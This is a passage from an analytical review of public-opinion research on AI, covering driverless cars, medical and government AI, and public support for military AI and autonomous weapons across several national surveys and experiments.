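| Autonomous weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Acceptance does not always rise when fear falls. Support for autonomous surgery fell slightly even though people became slightly less concerned about its safety. Respondents were generally more willing to support a civilian technology as public policy than to use it themselves. In 2020, for example, willingness to ride in an autonomous vehicle averaged 2.19, while support for autonomous vehicles averaged 2.41.

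In 2020, Horowitz and colleagues measured familiarity with AI by asking people about their use of it and giving them a short knowledge test. High familiarity was associated with 9 percent more support for autonomous vehicles than low familiarity, 10 percent more for surgery and 6 percent more for cyber defence, but no significant difference for weapons. These results came from the questions about use. Scores on the knowledge test did not predict support for any of the four uses, perhaps because the test was too hard.

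The researchers also proposed that people find it easier to hand a task to a machine if they already hand it to another person. Among respondents who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42 percent supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60 percent of those who had used one before the pandemic. This fits the idea, but two other tests gave it little support. People without a driving licence, who also leave the driving to others, were not significantly more supportive than licence holders. The researchers had also expected more support for autonomous surgery than for autonomous vehicles, because patients already hand control to a surgeon, but they found no significant difference.

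More recent surveys show that AI users are much more optimistic about the technology than non-users. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 39 percent of regular users expected AI to have mostly or entirely positive effects on society, and 26 percent expected negative effects. Among people who had used AI but not regularly, 14 percent were positive and 51 percent negative. Among those who had only seen others use it, the figures were 4 and 62 percent. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a similar gap among public sector workers in several countries, with 75 percent of users optimistic about AI in their field, compared with fewer than 40 percent of non-users.

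Using AI may have made these people more positive, but people who already like AI may also be more likely to use it, and this self-selection could produce the same gap. YouGov's occasional users fit either explanation. They may not have used AI enough to warm to it, or they may have tried it, disliked it and stopped. Some direct evidence supports self-selection. In a Pew Research Center survey that The Next Web (2026) describes, 51 percent of American adults did not use chatbots, and 60 percent of these non-users gave lack of interest as the reason, not lack of access or skill.

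Selection can make a group appear to change its mind. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of heavy users who expected AI to benefit the country rose from 23 to 29 percent, but the number of heavy users in the sample fell from 546 to 483. If the least enthusiastic users cut back, the share could have risen without anyone becoming more positive. The rise is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

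Judging by the Rutgers figures, using AI seems to have a limited effect on confidence in it. If using AI made a person 20 percentage points more likely to have confidence in it, the 22-point rise in use since 2024 should have increased overall confidence by 0.22 × 20, or about 4.4 points. Confidence hardly moved from 46 percent. Bad news about AI may have cancelled out an increase, but these figures provide no evidence that Americans lose their doubts as they start using it.

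### Experiments on use

Researchers can avoid self-selection by deciding at random who uses AI. In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of their 220 participants to have a short conversation with a chatbot in April 2023, when many people had not yet tried one. The conversation reduced fear of the chatbot itself and of AI in medicine. It did not reduce fear of more abstract or speculative uses or make people more hopeful about what AI could do for society, though an experiment this small could easily have missed modest effects.

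Longer use does not always increase trust. In *Dear Diary* (2024), a three-week randomised workplace trial, software developers came to like AI coding tools more, but their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Some enjoyed the tools even when the answers were wrong, because the suggestions gave them a new way to think about a problem. Students in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) more often gained trust after first using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and more often lost it after extended use, presumably because they had seen more of its mistakes.

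People may also come to feel less strongly about AI in either direction. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. The study had no comparison group without AI, so the change may have had other causes. Still, less fear does not necessarily mean more approval.

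Choice seems to matter even when everyone uses the same tool. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the researchers randomly varied the topics. Participants benefited more from emotional support when they had chosen to seek it, but conversations they had not chosen also changed their preferences for turning to AI or a person.

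All these experiments concern tools that people operate themselves. Yotam Margalit and a colleague tested how people respond when an algorithm makes a decision about them, in a field experiment that King's College London summarises. They recruited about 1,500 American online workers and told them that either an algorithm or a member of staff had assigned them to a better-paid or worse-paid task. Workers who were told that an algorithm had assigned their task were less satisfied and put in less effort, but they were no more or less supportive of using algorithms in public policy. This was true whether or not they had got the task they wanted. However, reading about risks of AI such as racial bias reduced workers' support, and reading about its benefits increased it.

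The workers may not have connected a small online job with decisions about parole or food aid. If so, becoming comfortable with a chatbot will not necessarily make people comfortable with an automated benefits office.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful case because pollsters have asked about them for a decade and people can now ride in them. AAA, the American motoring club, has regularly asked whether people would be afraid to ride in one. Even the earliest surveys showed that people did not reject all automation. *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (Automotive Fleet, 2016) reports that drivers trusted semi-autonomous features much more after using them. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that 59 percent wanted autonomous technology in their next car, although 78 percent were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving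 one.

The later figures come from Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* and CarSifu's *Americans don't trust self-driving cars, says US survey* (2025).

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | Automotive Fleet |
| Early 2017 | 78% | Gajanan |
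| Later in 2017 | 63% | Automotive Fleet |
| Early 2019 | 71% | Automotive Fleet |
| 2022 | 55% | Telematics Wire |
| 2023 | 68% | Telematics Wire |
| 2024 | 66% | Telematics Wire |
| January 2025 | about 60% | CarSifu |

Fear of self-driving cars was lower in 2025 than in 2016, but it did not fall steadily. Some of the difference may come from the survey's answer choices. In 2024, 25 percent of drivers said they were uncertain, and without that option they would have had to choose between fear and trust. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that only 13 percent of drivers trusted the cars in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2024.

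Accidents may explain the rises in fear, but annual polls are too infrequent to link a change to a single event. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that AAA blamed high-profile accidents when fear rose from 63 to 71 percent. Accidents explain the bigger jump, from 55 to 68 percent, less well. AAA published the 68 percent figure in March 2023, seven months before a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. In the survey after that accident, fear was two points lower.

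Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the company matches its cars with human drivers on similar roads, and a low crash rate does not rule out unusual failures such as the Cruise accident.

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a survey of 8,567 American adults from February and March 2026, in which 7 percent said they had ridden in one. Of these, 72 percent would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of everyone else.

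Self-selection could explain even this gap. Of every 1,000 adults, about 247 were comfortable with the cars and about 70 had taken a ride, including about 50 of the comfortable ones. If riding changed nobody's mind, then 20 percent of the people who were already comfortable had taken a ride (50 of 247), compared with just under 3 percent of the others (20 of 753). That difference is quite possible, because few people pay to do something that scares them. Riders were also more likely to be men, to be between 25 and 44, and to have high incomes and graduate degrees, and all these groups were more comfortable with the cars in general.

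The 7 percent figure may be too high, since it would amount to nearly 19 million adults and driverless taxis operate in only a few cities. Some respondents may have counted an airport shuttle or a friend's car with advanced driver assistance. If so, the survey's "riders" include people who are simply enthusiastic about such technology.

Researchers could measure the effect of riding by offering free rides to a random half of a sample. They would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, because the people who accept are probably less afraid to begin with. Suppose 40 percent of those offered a ride take it, and 33 percent of everyone offered one later feel comfortable, compared with 25 percent of those not offered one. If the offer had no effect on people who turned it down, the ride raised the share of riders who feel comfortable by 20 percentage points (8 / 0.4).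 A follow-up some months later would show whether the effect lasted.

Even if rides reduce fear, they may not reduce the demand for control. Batur and Pendyala found that about three in four Americans wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and that riders wanted this as much as people who had never been in a driverless car. Many riders apparently find the service useful enough to accept it without this option.

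### Health care and public services

Patients cannot try out a diagnostic program as easily as passengers can try a taxi, and evidence that the program works may not reassure them. Biały and colleagues describe a 2020 American study in which people trusted human doctors more than AI, and hearing that AI was better at diagnosis did not increase their trust in it. Their trust in AI rose a great deal when the researchers let them choose between the two while strongly nudging them towards AI. The nudge makes the size of the effect hard to interpret, but the result fits the idea that choice reduces resistance.

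Many people accept medical AI despite serious worries about it. In a small British survey on using AI to decide who receives a donated liver, 69 percent of 172 respondents found this acceptable, although almost 62 percent thought AI would make health care less humane. That worry was the strongest predictor of who objected.

Acceptance also depends on who runs the system. In British interviews about AI in childbirth care, participants trusted universities and the National Health Service more than private companies to develop it, because they expected these institutions to put the public good before profit. In two online surveys, Germans were also more willing to share their health data with public institutions than with companies. But trust in the organisation is not always enough. In a 2023 Japanese survey, people generally trusted the health system, yet many still preferred human caregivers.

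Several studies in the Manchester review, including those in Thailand and Taiwan, found that people who trusted their government more also tended to trust its use of AI in public services more. In a Belgian experiment, telling people that a government project followed ethical principles for AI had little effect on their trust or support. Their existing privacy concerns and existing trust in government or AI predicted their answers better.

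There is no pooled figure for whether fear or trust matters more, but individual results suggest the two affect different judgements. Trust in an institution helps explain whom people will allow to run a system, but is less useful for explaining how much they will let the system do. In a German experiment, people considered government decisions more legitimate when AI supported an official than when it replaced one, and considered fully automated decisions illegitimate. In Japan, people trusted a government chatbot more for advice on sorting waste than for advice on raising children, even though the government would provide both.

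Americans expect more from AI in medical research than in government services. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent a negative one, while 24 percent expected a positive effect on the effectiveness of government services and 31 percent a negative one. Support for AI in medical research does not imply support for its use in patient care, however. Opinion was divided when a Quinnipiac University poll asked in March about health care more broadly.

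Distrust of government AI can also come from real failures. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to detect child benefit fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. A falsely accused parent has good reason to distrust both the software and the officials who relied on it, and researchers could hardly use a survey to measure how much of her opposition to the next system comes from distrust of each.

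## How attitudes to AI in general carry over to military AI

Most people never see military AI at work, so they have to judge it by other things, such as their opinion of AI in general, their moral principles or their view of war. If their opinion of AI in general matters most, news about chatbots and job losses will also affect which military uses of AI they accept. If moral principles matter most, someone may enjoy using AI every day and still oppose letting it choose whom to kill.

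### A British questionnaire and four focus groups

In spring 2022 a team of British psychologists ran a survey and four focus groups on AI in defence. One member, Sarah Knight, worked for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

A team of psychologists surveyed 1,590 people to develop the Attitudes toward AI in Defense scale. Respondents rated 29 statements, each beginning "The use of AI in Defense could", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The psychologists used factor analysis on half of the sample to choose 15 statements to keep, and tested the result on the other half. Nine of the 15 describe good outcomes, such as saving lives and protecting frontline staff, and six describe bad ones, such as spying on the public and making errors that cause collateral damage.

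The two factors, positive and negative outcomes, explained 42.5 percent of the variance in the answers. The rest had other sources, such as how people understood a particular statement. The correlation between the two factors was only 0.11, so people who expected more good outcomes did not expect fewer bad ones. Average scores were about 3.6 for good outcomes and 3.7 for bad ones. Both are above 3 partly because of the word "could", since almost any technology could lead to unforeseen consequences.

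The finished scale is a poor measure of moral objections and of fear of extinction. The original list included statements that AI in defence could be morally wrong, override essential human input in critical situations and threaten human existence, but the final version includes none of them. The psychologists removed the statement about moral wrong because it was linked to both factors, and the one about human input because it was too weakly linked to either. Such removals are normal when building a consistent scale, but they leave people who object to military AI on principle with no statement that expresses their objection.

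The survey also measured general attitudes to AI. People with more positive general attitudes expected more good outcomes from AI in defence (standardised coefficient 0.64), and people with more negative general attitudes expected more bad outcomes (0.45). Both results are consistent with attitudes carrying over from civilian to military AI. But people with more negative general attitudes also expected more good outcomes (0.40), which is hard to explain as carry-over.

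*Public perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in Defence* (Hadlington, Karanika-Murray and colleagues, 2024) draws on focus groups held online in May 2022. It reports 20 participants, although its breakdown by group adds up to 21. The researchers grouped people by age, and nobody in the breakdown was between 41 and 50. Each discussion lasted about an hour and moved from AI in general to AI in defence.

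Participants wanted people to make the critical decisions, even though they worried that the people who build AI would pass on their biases to it. They also wanted someone to be accountable. One asked who would be responsible if AI chose to bomb a compound that turned out to be a school: the programmer, the person overseeing the drone, or the people in the room. Participants were much more comfortable with bomb disposal, scouting and early missile warning, which keep people safe.

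Participants found it hard to learn what armed forces were doing with AI. They distrusted the news media and found technical material difficult, and some could not tell whether they knew of a technology from the news or from a film. Some argued that voters need to be informed about military AI, but participants also accepted that publishing too much would help an enemy. Only a few mentioned AI "going rogue" or starting a nuclear war by mistake.

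The researchers recruited participants through a university psychology department's databases and social media, so people interested in research or AI may have been more likely to join. The groups were also too small to compare participants of different ages.

### Misconceptions and moral objections

Hadlington and colleagues worry that public misconceptions could lead to excessive regulation and delay systems useful for Britain's defence. They also warn that people who trust AI too much may expose themselves to abuse. The concern about misconceptions is reasonable when an objection depends on a factual error. Someone who opposes software for scheduling truck repairs because they think it can fire missiles will probably change their mind when they learn what it does.

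Many of the objections in the focus groups were moral judgements, not factual errors. A woman who believes that only a person should decide to kill may fully understand the software. Learning how little time an officer has to check each target might even strengthen her view. The participant who asked about the bombed school also raised a problem that experts have not solved. Jungherr and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable when an opaque system causes harm.

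Correcting misconceptions would not always increase acceptance. Many participants thought that AI acts only within limits that humans set. Hadlington and colleagues consider this a misunderstanding, because AI can learn and a definition of AI by the US Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body, includes working "without significant human oversight". People who gave up this comforting belief might become more worried. Hadlington and colleagues also treated participants' belief that military AI was already widespread as a misconception, but by 2026 Jungherr and colleagues were calling military AI a fixture of modern conflict.

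An experiment could show how much opposition comes from factual errors. Researchers would give a random half of a sample an accurate explanation of how a military system works, then compare the two halves. Objections based on errors should be less common in the informed half, while moral objections should be about as common in both. Neither British study ran this test, so the claim that misconceptions drive opposition remains a guess.

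### Six military uses in nine countries

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed many more people and asked about specific uses. The polling company Ipsos interviewed 9,000 people online for them between late January and early March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so acceptance here means judging a use appropriate. The first column of figures below is the average of the nine national averages.

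| Military use of AI | Nine countries | UK | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-lethal* | | | | |
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| *Lethal* | | | | |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
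| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

Within each group of three, the AI does more and people do less from one row to the next. This shift made little difference to the ratings for non-lethal uses. For lethal uses, the average rating was about 0.4 points lower for AI that carries out attacks alone than for AI that suggests them. The autonomous lethal system was the least accepted use in every country.

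Of the 54 national averages, only the British rating of the autonomous lethal system is below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale (Jungherr and colleagues once give the midpoint as 3.5). They conclude that people are "conditionally permissive" about military AI. Biały and colleagues report that studies from the mid-2010s found majorities opposed to the use of AI in the military, but those studies asked different questions, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show whether attitudes have changed.

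The averages in the table probably make people look a little more permissive than they are. Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and the share who did so ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France. About 1,100 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses, and the averages leave them out. These people tended to see less benefit in AI and to object more to lethal autonomy, so they would probably have given lower ratings than the others. For their regressions, Jungherr and colleagues estimated the missing answers from each person's other answers.

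The wording may also have raised the ratings. The autonomous lethal system is described as a "defence system", which sounds less threatening than a weapon sent to hunt people down. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that people with moral objections would probably oppose an offensive version more strongly.

### What predicts support

Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings into one index of support and used regression to predict it from other answers. All the attitudes in the model are scored from 1 to 7. Perceived benefits and risks come from four statements each about AI in society, none of which mentions the military. Principled opposition comes from three statements, for example that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms. Hawkishness, a general readiness to see military force as necessary or legitimate, comes from four statements about war and the armed forces.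 The model also includes age, gender and education, and gives each country its own baseline.

The researchers then repeated the analysis for the autonomous lethal system alone, although they had not originally planned to do so. A two-point rise in an attitude changes expected support by twice that attitude's coefficient. For perceived benefits, the change is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 points.

| Attitude | Coefficient, all six uses | Two-point rise | Coefficient, autonomous lethal system | Two-point rise |
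|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.45 | +0.90 | 0.53 | +1.06 |
| Hawkishness | 0.17 | +0.34 | 0.09 | +0.18 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.15 | +0.30 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.04 | +0.08 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.07 | +0.14 |

Perceived benefits had by far the largest coefficient, more than twice that of hawkishness. Together, the predictors accounted for about 39 percent of the variance in the index. Before the researchers added any attitudes to the model, only about 5 percent of the variance lay between countries, so two randomly chosen Germans could easily disagree more than the average German and the average American.

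Principled opposition to killer robots made almost no difference to support for military AI as a whole, because only two of the six uses involve a machine that attacks or jams the enemy by itself, and only one of those involves a machine that kills by itself. The coefficient for principled opposition was slightly positive for the non-lethal uses (0.03), slightly negative for the lethal ones (−0.06), and clearly negative for the autonomous lethal system (−0.13). On this evidence, people who reject killer robots on principle do not also reject uses such as satellite analysis.

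Even for the autonomous lethal system, the coefficient is surprisingly small. According to the model, someone who completely agreed that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable would rate the system only 0.78 points lower (6 × 0.13) than someone who completely disagreed, if they were otherwise alike. In Spain, average agreement with that statement was 5.71, yet the average rating of the autonomous lethal system was 4.87, well above the midpoint. Some Spaniards may have seen a defence system as different from a weapon, and others may have answered inconsistently.

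Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people treat military AI as an extension of the AI they know, and that "smart toasters" may matter more than killer robots. The survey supports only part of this. It measured beliefs about society, not experience with AI products. Two of its four benefit statements are also closely related to defence: that AI will help governments manage crises, and that it will help humanity deal with existential threats. A respondent who agrees with these has already accepted part of the case for military AI, so the coefficient of 0.45 may overstate how far attitudes carry over from civilian life.

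Evidence about experience with AI is less favourable to the toaster theory. In the American surveys by Horowitz and colleagues, people more familiar with AI were more supportive of autonomous vehicles and surgery, but not of autonomous weapons. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, talking to a chatbot reduced fear of the chatbot but not of more abstract uses of AI. Someone can come to like an AI product without becoming more optimistic about what AI will do for society, and in the nine-country survey only that optimism is linked to support for military AI.

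Jungherr (2026), in *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, reports that perceived benefits also strongly predicted support for police uses such as live facial recognition and crime prediction in the same nine countries. He advises policymakers to explain what technology contributes to society as a whole rather than rely on promoting single applications. This would increase support only if beliefs about benefits cause it. Trust in government may instead lead people both to expect AI to do good and to approve of its use by soldiers and police, in which case praising AI's benefits might achieve little.

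### Why perceived risk is linked to more support

Jungherr and colleagues had not expected the positive coefficient for perceived risk, but it is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12.

The risk score averages four fears: that AI will cause mass unemployment, make people lose control over their lives, help parties manipulate voters, and threaten humanity's existence if its development goes unchecked. The result therefore does not show that fear of extinction in particular is linked to support. The statement about control concerns people's control over their own lives, which they could lose even if companies kept control of their AI systems.

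#### What holding benefits fixed does

The positive coefficient for risk compares people who see the same benefits in AI and share the other attitudes in the model, so it does not mean that worried people are more supportive overall. For example, a woman might rate the benefits of AI at 5 and its risks at 4, while an otherwise identical man rates the benefits at 4 and the risks at 6. His higher risk score adds 0.20 to his predicted support, but his lower benefit score subtracts 0.45, so the model predicts that he will be 0.25 points less supportive than she is.

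Whether worried people are more or less supportive overall depends on how perceived risks and benefits are related. If the other predictors are set aside, the expected difference in support between people one point apart on risk is

0.10 + 0.45 × *d*

where *d* is the average difference in their benefit scores. If people who see one more point of risk see more than 0.22 points less benefit, the result is negative, and worried people are less supportive.

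Jungherr and colleagues' supplement reports variance inflation factors, which show how far each predictor overlaps with all the others, but not the simple correlations of perceived risk with support or with perceived benefit. The factor for perceived risk is 1.18. Since a variance inflation factor equals 1 / (1 − *R*²), the other predictors together explain *R*² = 1 − 1/1.18, or about 15 percent, of the variance in perceived risk. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can therefore be no stronger than √0.15, or about 0.39, in either direction.

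The standard deviation is about 1.4 for the benefit scores and about 1.3 for the risk scores, so *d* must lie between roughly −0.42 and +0.42. The difference in support per point of risk then lies between −0.09 and +0.29. On the published figures, worried people could therefore be slightly less supportive than others, about equally supportive, or more supportive. The positive coefficient still needs an explanation, because one might expect people who see equal benefits to become more cautious as they see more risk.

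#### Strategic necessity

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people want their own country to have military AI because they think AI is dangerous. If a rival will have it anyway, a military without it could be helpless. This is the logic of a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself out of fear of the other.

The rest of the survey gives this idea little support, though it is plausible. The idea implies that people who doubt that international rules can keep the peace should be more supportive of military AI, but they were less supportive, as confidence in the international order had a positive coefficient of its own. The link between perceived risk and support was fairly similar across the nine countries, when it should have been stronger where people feel threatened by a neighbour, as in Finland and Taiwan. The best evidence for the idea is that people who distrusted Russia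 more were slightly more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. The survey did not ask whether respondents expected rivals to develop military AI, which would have been a more direct test.

#### AI as a powerful technology

Another suggestion is that a high risk score partly reflects a belief that AI is powerful. Someone who thinks AI will change everything may expect it to destroy jobs, help cure diseases and win wars, while someone who thinks it is mostly hype will see little danger or military use in it. Jungherr and colleagues relate this to research on the affect heuristic, but that heuristic would usually produce the opposite pattern, in which people who see more risk see less benefit.

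Familiarity could have a similar effect. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more concerned about certain risks. The nine-country model does not include knowledge or use of AI. Education, a very rough substitute, was not linked to support for the six uses. Researchers could test whether belief in AI's power explains the link between perceived risk and support by asking people how much AI will change the world, for better or worse, and adding the answer to the model. If the coefficient of perceived risk then fell to about zero, this belief would be a good explanation.

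#### A habit of agreeing

A simpler explanation, which Jungherr and colleagues do not discuss, is that some respondents tend to agree with any survey statement or to choose high numbers. If two people hold the same opinions but one rates everything a point higher, she will appear both to see more risk in AI and to be more supportive of its military use. Controlling for respondents' benefit scores removes only part of this effect, because the four statements behind those scores measure the tendency imprecisely.

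The questionnaire is vulnerable to this problem. Among the attitude statements that the researchers used as predictors, only the statement that military force is never justified is worded so that agreement lowers the score. Another statement is that respondents' own country should do everything it can to prevent attacks by expansionist states, including using military force. If these two statements were exact opposites, a consistent person's answers would add up to 8. In Taiwan the averages were 5.48 and 5.31, a total of 10.79, and the total was above 8 in all nine countries. The statements are not perfect opposites, and translation may have affected the answers, but many people seem to have agreed with both.

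A habit of agreeing with statements would also explain other odd results. The coefficient for confidence in the international order was positive, although the researchers expected a negative one, and it was the same size as the coefficient for perceived risk. People who opposed autonomous weapons on principle were slightly more supportive of non-lethal uses, and it is hard to see why a moral objection to such weapons would increase support for AI that plans evacuations. In the 2022 British survey, people with negative attitudes to AI expected more good outcomes from it in defence, and that scale also has no reverse-worded statements.

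There is also evidence against this explanation. A person who always chose high numbers would score high on both trust in major powers and the six uses, but trust in major powers had a slightly negative coefficient for those uses. Ipsos also removed people who gave identical answers throughout a block of questions, if they had answered suspiciously fast or if the block contained a reversed statement. This would remove careless respondents but not those with a milder tendency to agree. The ratings of military uses ran from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate", so the explanation requires a habit of choosing high numbers, not just of saying yes.

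These explanations are compatible, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which of them are correct. The habit of agreeing is the easiest to test. Researchers could word half of the risk statements in reverse, for instance that AI will create as many jobs as it destroys. If the positive coefficient then disappeared, researchers would not need to explain why fear makes people want military AI.

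### Estonian research on military AI

A survey in Estonia seems to contradict the nine-country survey. According to Hadlington and colleagues, the Estonian survey, by Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner (online 2023, journal issue 2025), found that people with a positive view of AI also viewed its military uses more positively and considered them less risky. People who saw AI as a threat considered military AI riskier and had more doubts about its ability to make decisions.

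The two surveys' findings agree for people who like AI and differ only for people who fear it. Lillemäe and colleagues related fear of AI to how risky military AI seemed, while Jungherr and colleagues related it to how appropriate military AI seemed. Someone can consider military AI both risky and appropriate. For example, an Estonian who fears AI might expect armed robots to make terrible mistakes and still want the army to have them because Estonia borders Russia.

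The Estonian result shows that fear of AI in general predicts fear of military AI, but not that it lowers support for military AI. A link between the two fears is less surprising than a link between fear and rejection would be, because a person who thinks AI in general is a threat has little reason to make an exception for AI with weapons.

Other Estonian work suggests that people's acceptance depends on human control. *Lay representations of artificial intelligence and autonomous military machines* (Wagner, Viidalepp and colleagues, 2023) analysed focus groups on armed and unarmed self-driving military ground vehicles. Participants found the technology opaque and wanted help understanding it. *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots study shows* (Research in Estonia, 2022) describes a related project by Estonian, Austrian and Norwegian scientists. Wolfgang Wagner, a social psychologist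 at the University of Tartu, concluded from it that most civilians would accept such vehicles only if a human controlled them at all times.

This condition is stricter than the nine-country averages suggest, since people in eight of the nine countries rated even the autonomous lethal system above the midpoint on average. The questions may explain the difference. Asking people whether a human must always be in control draws attention to what could go wrong without one, while asking them to rate a defence system that destroys enemy units also draws attention to the enemy.

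To learn how fear affects support, researchers would have to ask the same people how risky they think AI is in general, how risky they think a particular military system is, and whether their armed forces should use it. Fear of AI might reduce support by making the system seem riskier, but also increase it by making rivals seem more dangerous. If the two effects were about equal, fear would seem to have no effect on support, even though it had changed many people's reasons for their answers.

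## What makes people accept or reject autonomous weapons

Researchers have used survey experiments to find out which facts change people's minds about autonomous weapons, such as who else is building them or how often they hit the wrong people. Most participants have been Americans, and nearly all the wars described to them have been hypothetical.

### The dispute between Carpenter and Horowitz

In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, citing the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war for situations that no specific rule covers. The clause refers to the "dictates of the public conscience", so opinion polls matter to the legal case. If most people find a weapon abhorrent, campaigners can argue that states have a legal reason to give it up.

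Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through YouGov in 2013. Her openDemocracy article *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* reports that 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 26 percent supported them and 18 percent were unsure. Nearly 40 percent were strongly opposed. Asked to explain their answers, opponents most often said that machines cannot judge a situation as well as humans can, and some called the idea terrifying. Supporters most often wanted to protect American troops, and according to Good Authority few of them mentioned foreign civilians. Active-duty troops were the most opposed group, though a sample of 1,000 would include only a handful of them.

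*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) defends an experiment that built on an earlier survey. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, because opinion could still change with the context.

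In *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter replied that Horowitz had given people only reasons to approve. None of his questions mentioned civilian deaths or malfunctions, which her own respondents had worried about. She compared his questions to polls that assume drone strikes are legal and effective. The political scientist Sarah Kreps had found that support for drones fell when pollsters dropped those assumptions, and fell further when they mentioned civilian casualties.

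Horowitz answered that the public already opposed the weapons, so the useful test was whether good news about them would weaken that opposition. He suspected that bad news would strengthen it. He also doubted that a neutral question exists. Most people know little about autonomous weapons and may make up an opinion on the spot, and someone who opposes all weapons will oppose these whether or not a machine picks the targets. In a comment under Horowitz's post, Carpenter said that she had no objection to survey experiments as such, but that he had measured what people find expedient rather than what they find right, which is what conscience concerns.

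Horowitz's results support his modest claim that context affects support for autonomous weapons, but they do not show that opposition is easily changed. Without any added context, 48 percent of his respondents opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Carpenter writes that 50 percent were still opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. If both figures are right, the extra support came mainly from undecided people, and opposition hardly changed.

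Carpenter's preference for unprompted answers also has a weakness. In a real debate about buying or using these weapons, ministers and generals would repeatedly cite the need to protect troops and keep up with rivals. If those arguments changed people's minds, public opposition would not restrain a government for long.

### Weapons that other countries already have

Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled autonomous weapons between April 25 and May 5, 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48 percent opposed US development of such weapons for conflicts with other countries and 39 percent supported it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, support rose to 53 percent and opposition fell to 32 percent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support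 rose by 13 points to 25 percent.

The answers to the first question resemble those in earlier American surveys and in Ipsos' 2018 poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*.

| Survey of Americans | What people judged | Oppose | Support | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013 | Autonomous weapons | 55% | 26% | 18% |
| Horowitz, published 2016 | Similar question, no added context | 48% | 38% | 15% |
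| Ipsos, 2018 | Use of the weapons in war | 52% | 24% | 24% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Development by the United States | 48% | 39% | 13% |

The surveys' samples and wording differ too much to reveal a trend, but about half of Americans opposed autonomous weapons in each survey. Support varied more, partly because the share of people without an opinion also varied.

When Gallup added the rivals to its question, opposition dropped by 16 points, a third of its original level. This was apparently not a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both versions in a row, some may have assumed that the second called for a different answer. A random half of the sample should have received only the second version.

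It is also a little odd that the added condition made such a difference, because 87 percent of respondents in the same survey thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Most therefore expected hostile AI before Gallup mentioned anyone else's weapons. The second question may have drawn their attention to the threat more than it changed their beliefs.

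In The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz says that people's moral qualms "go away" when they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying autonomous weapons. Gallup's figures suggest a weaker effect, since nearly a third of Americans remained opposed.

There is better evidence that information about other countries has an effect of its own. *AI on the Battlefield*, by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, surveyed 2,500 Americans. In an experiment within the survey, learning that either rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for these weapons.

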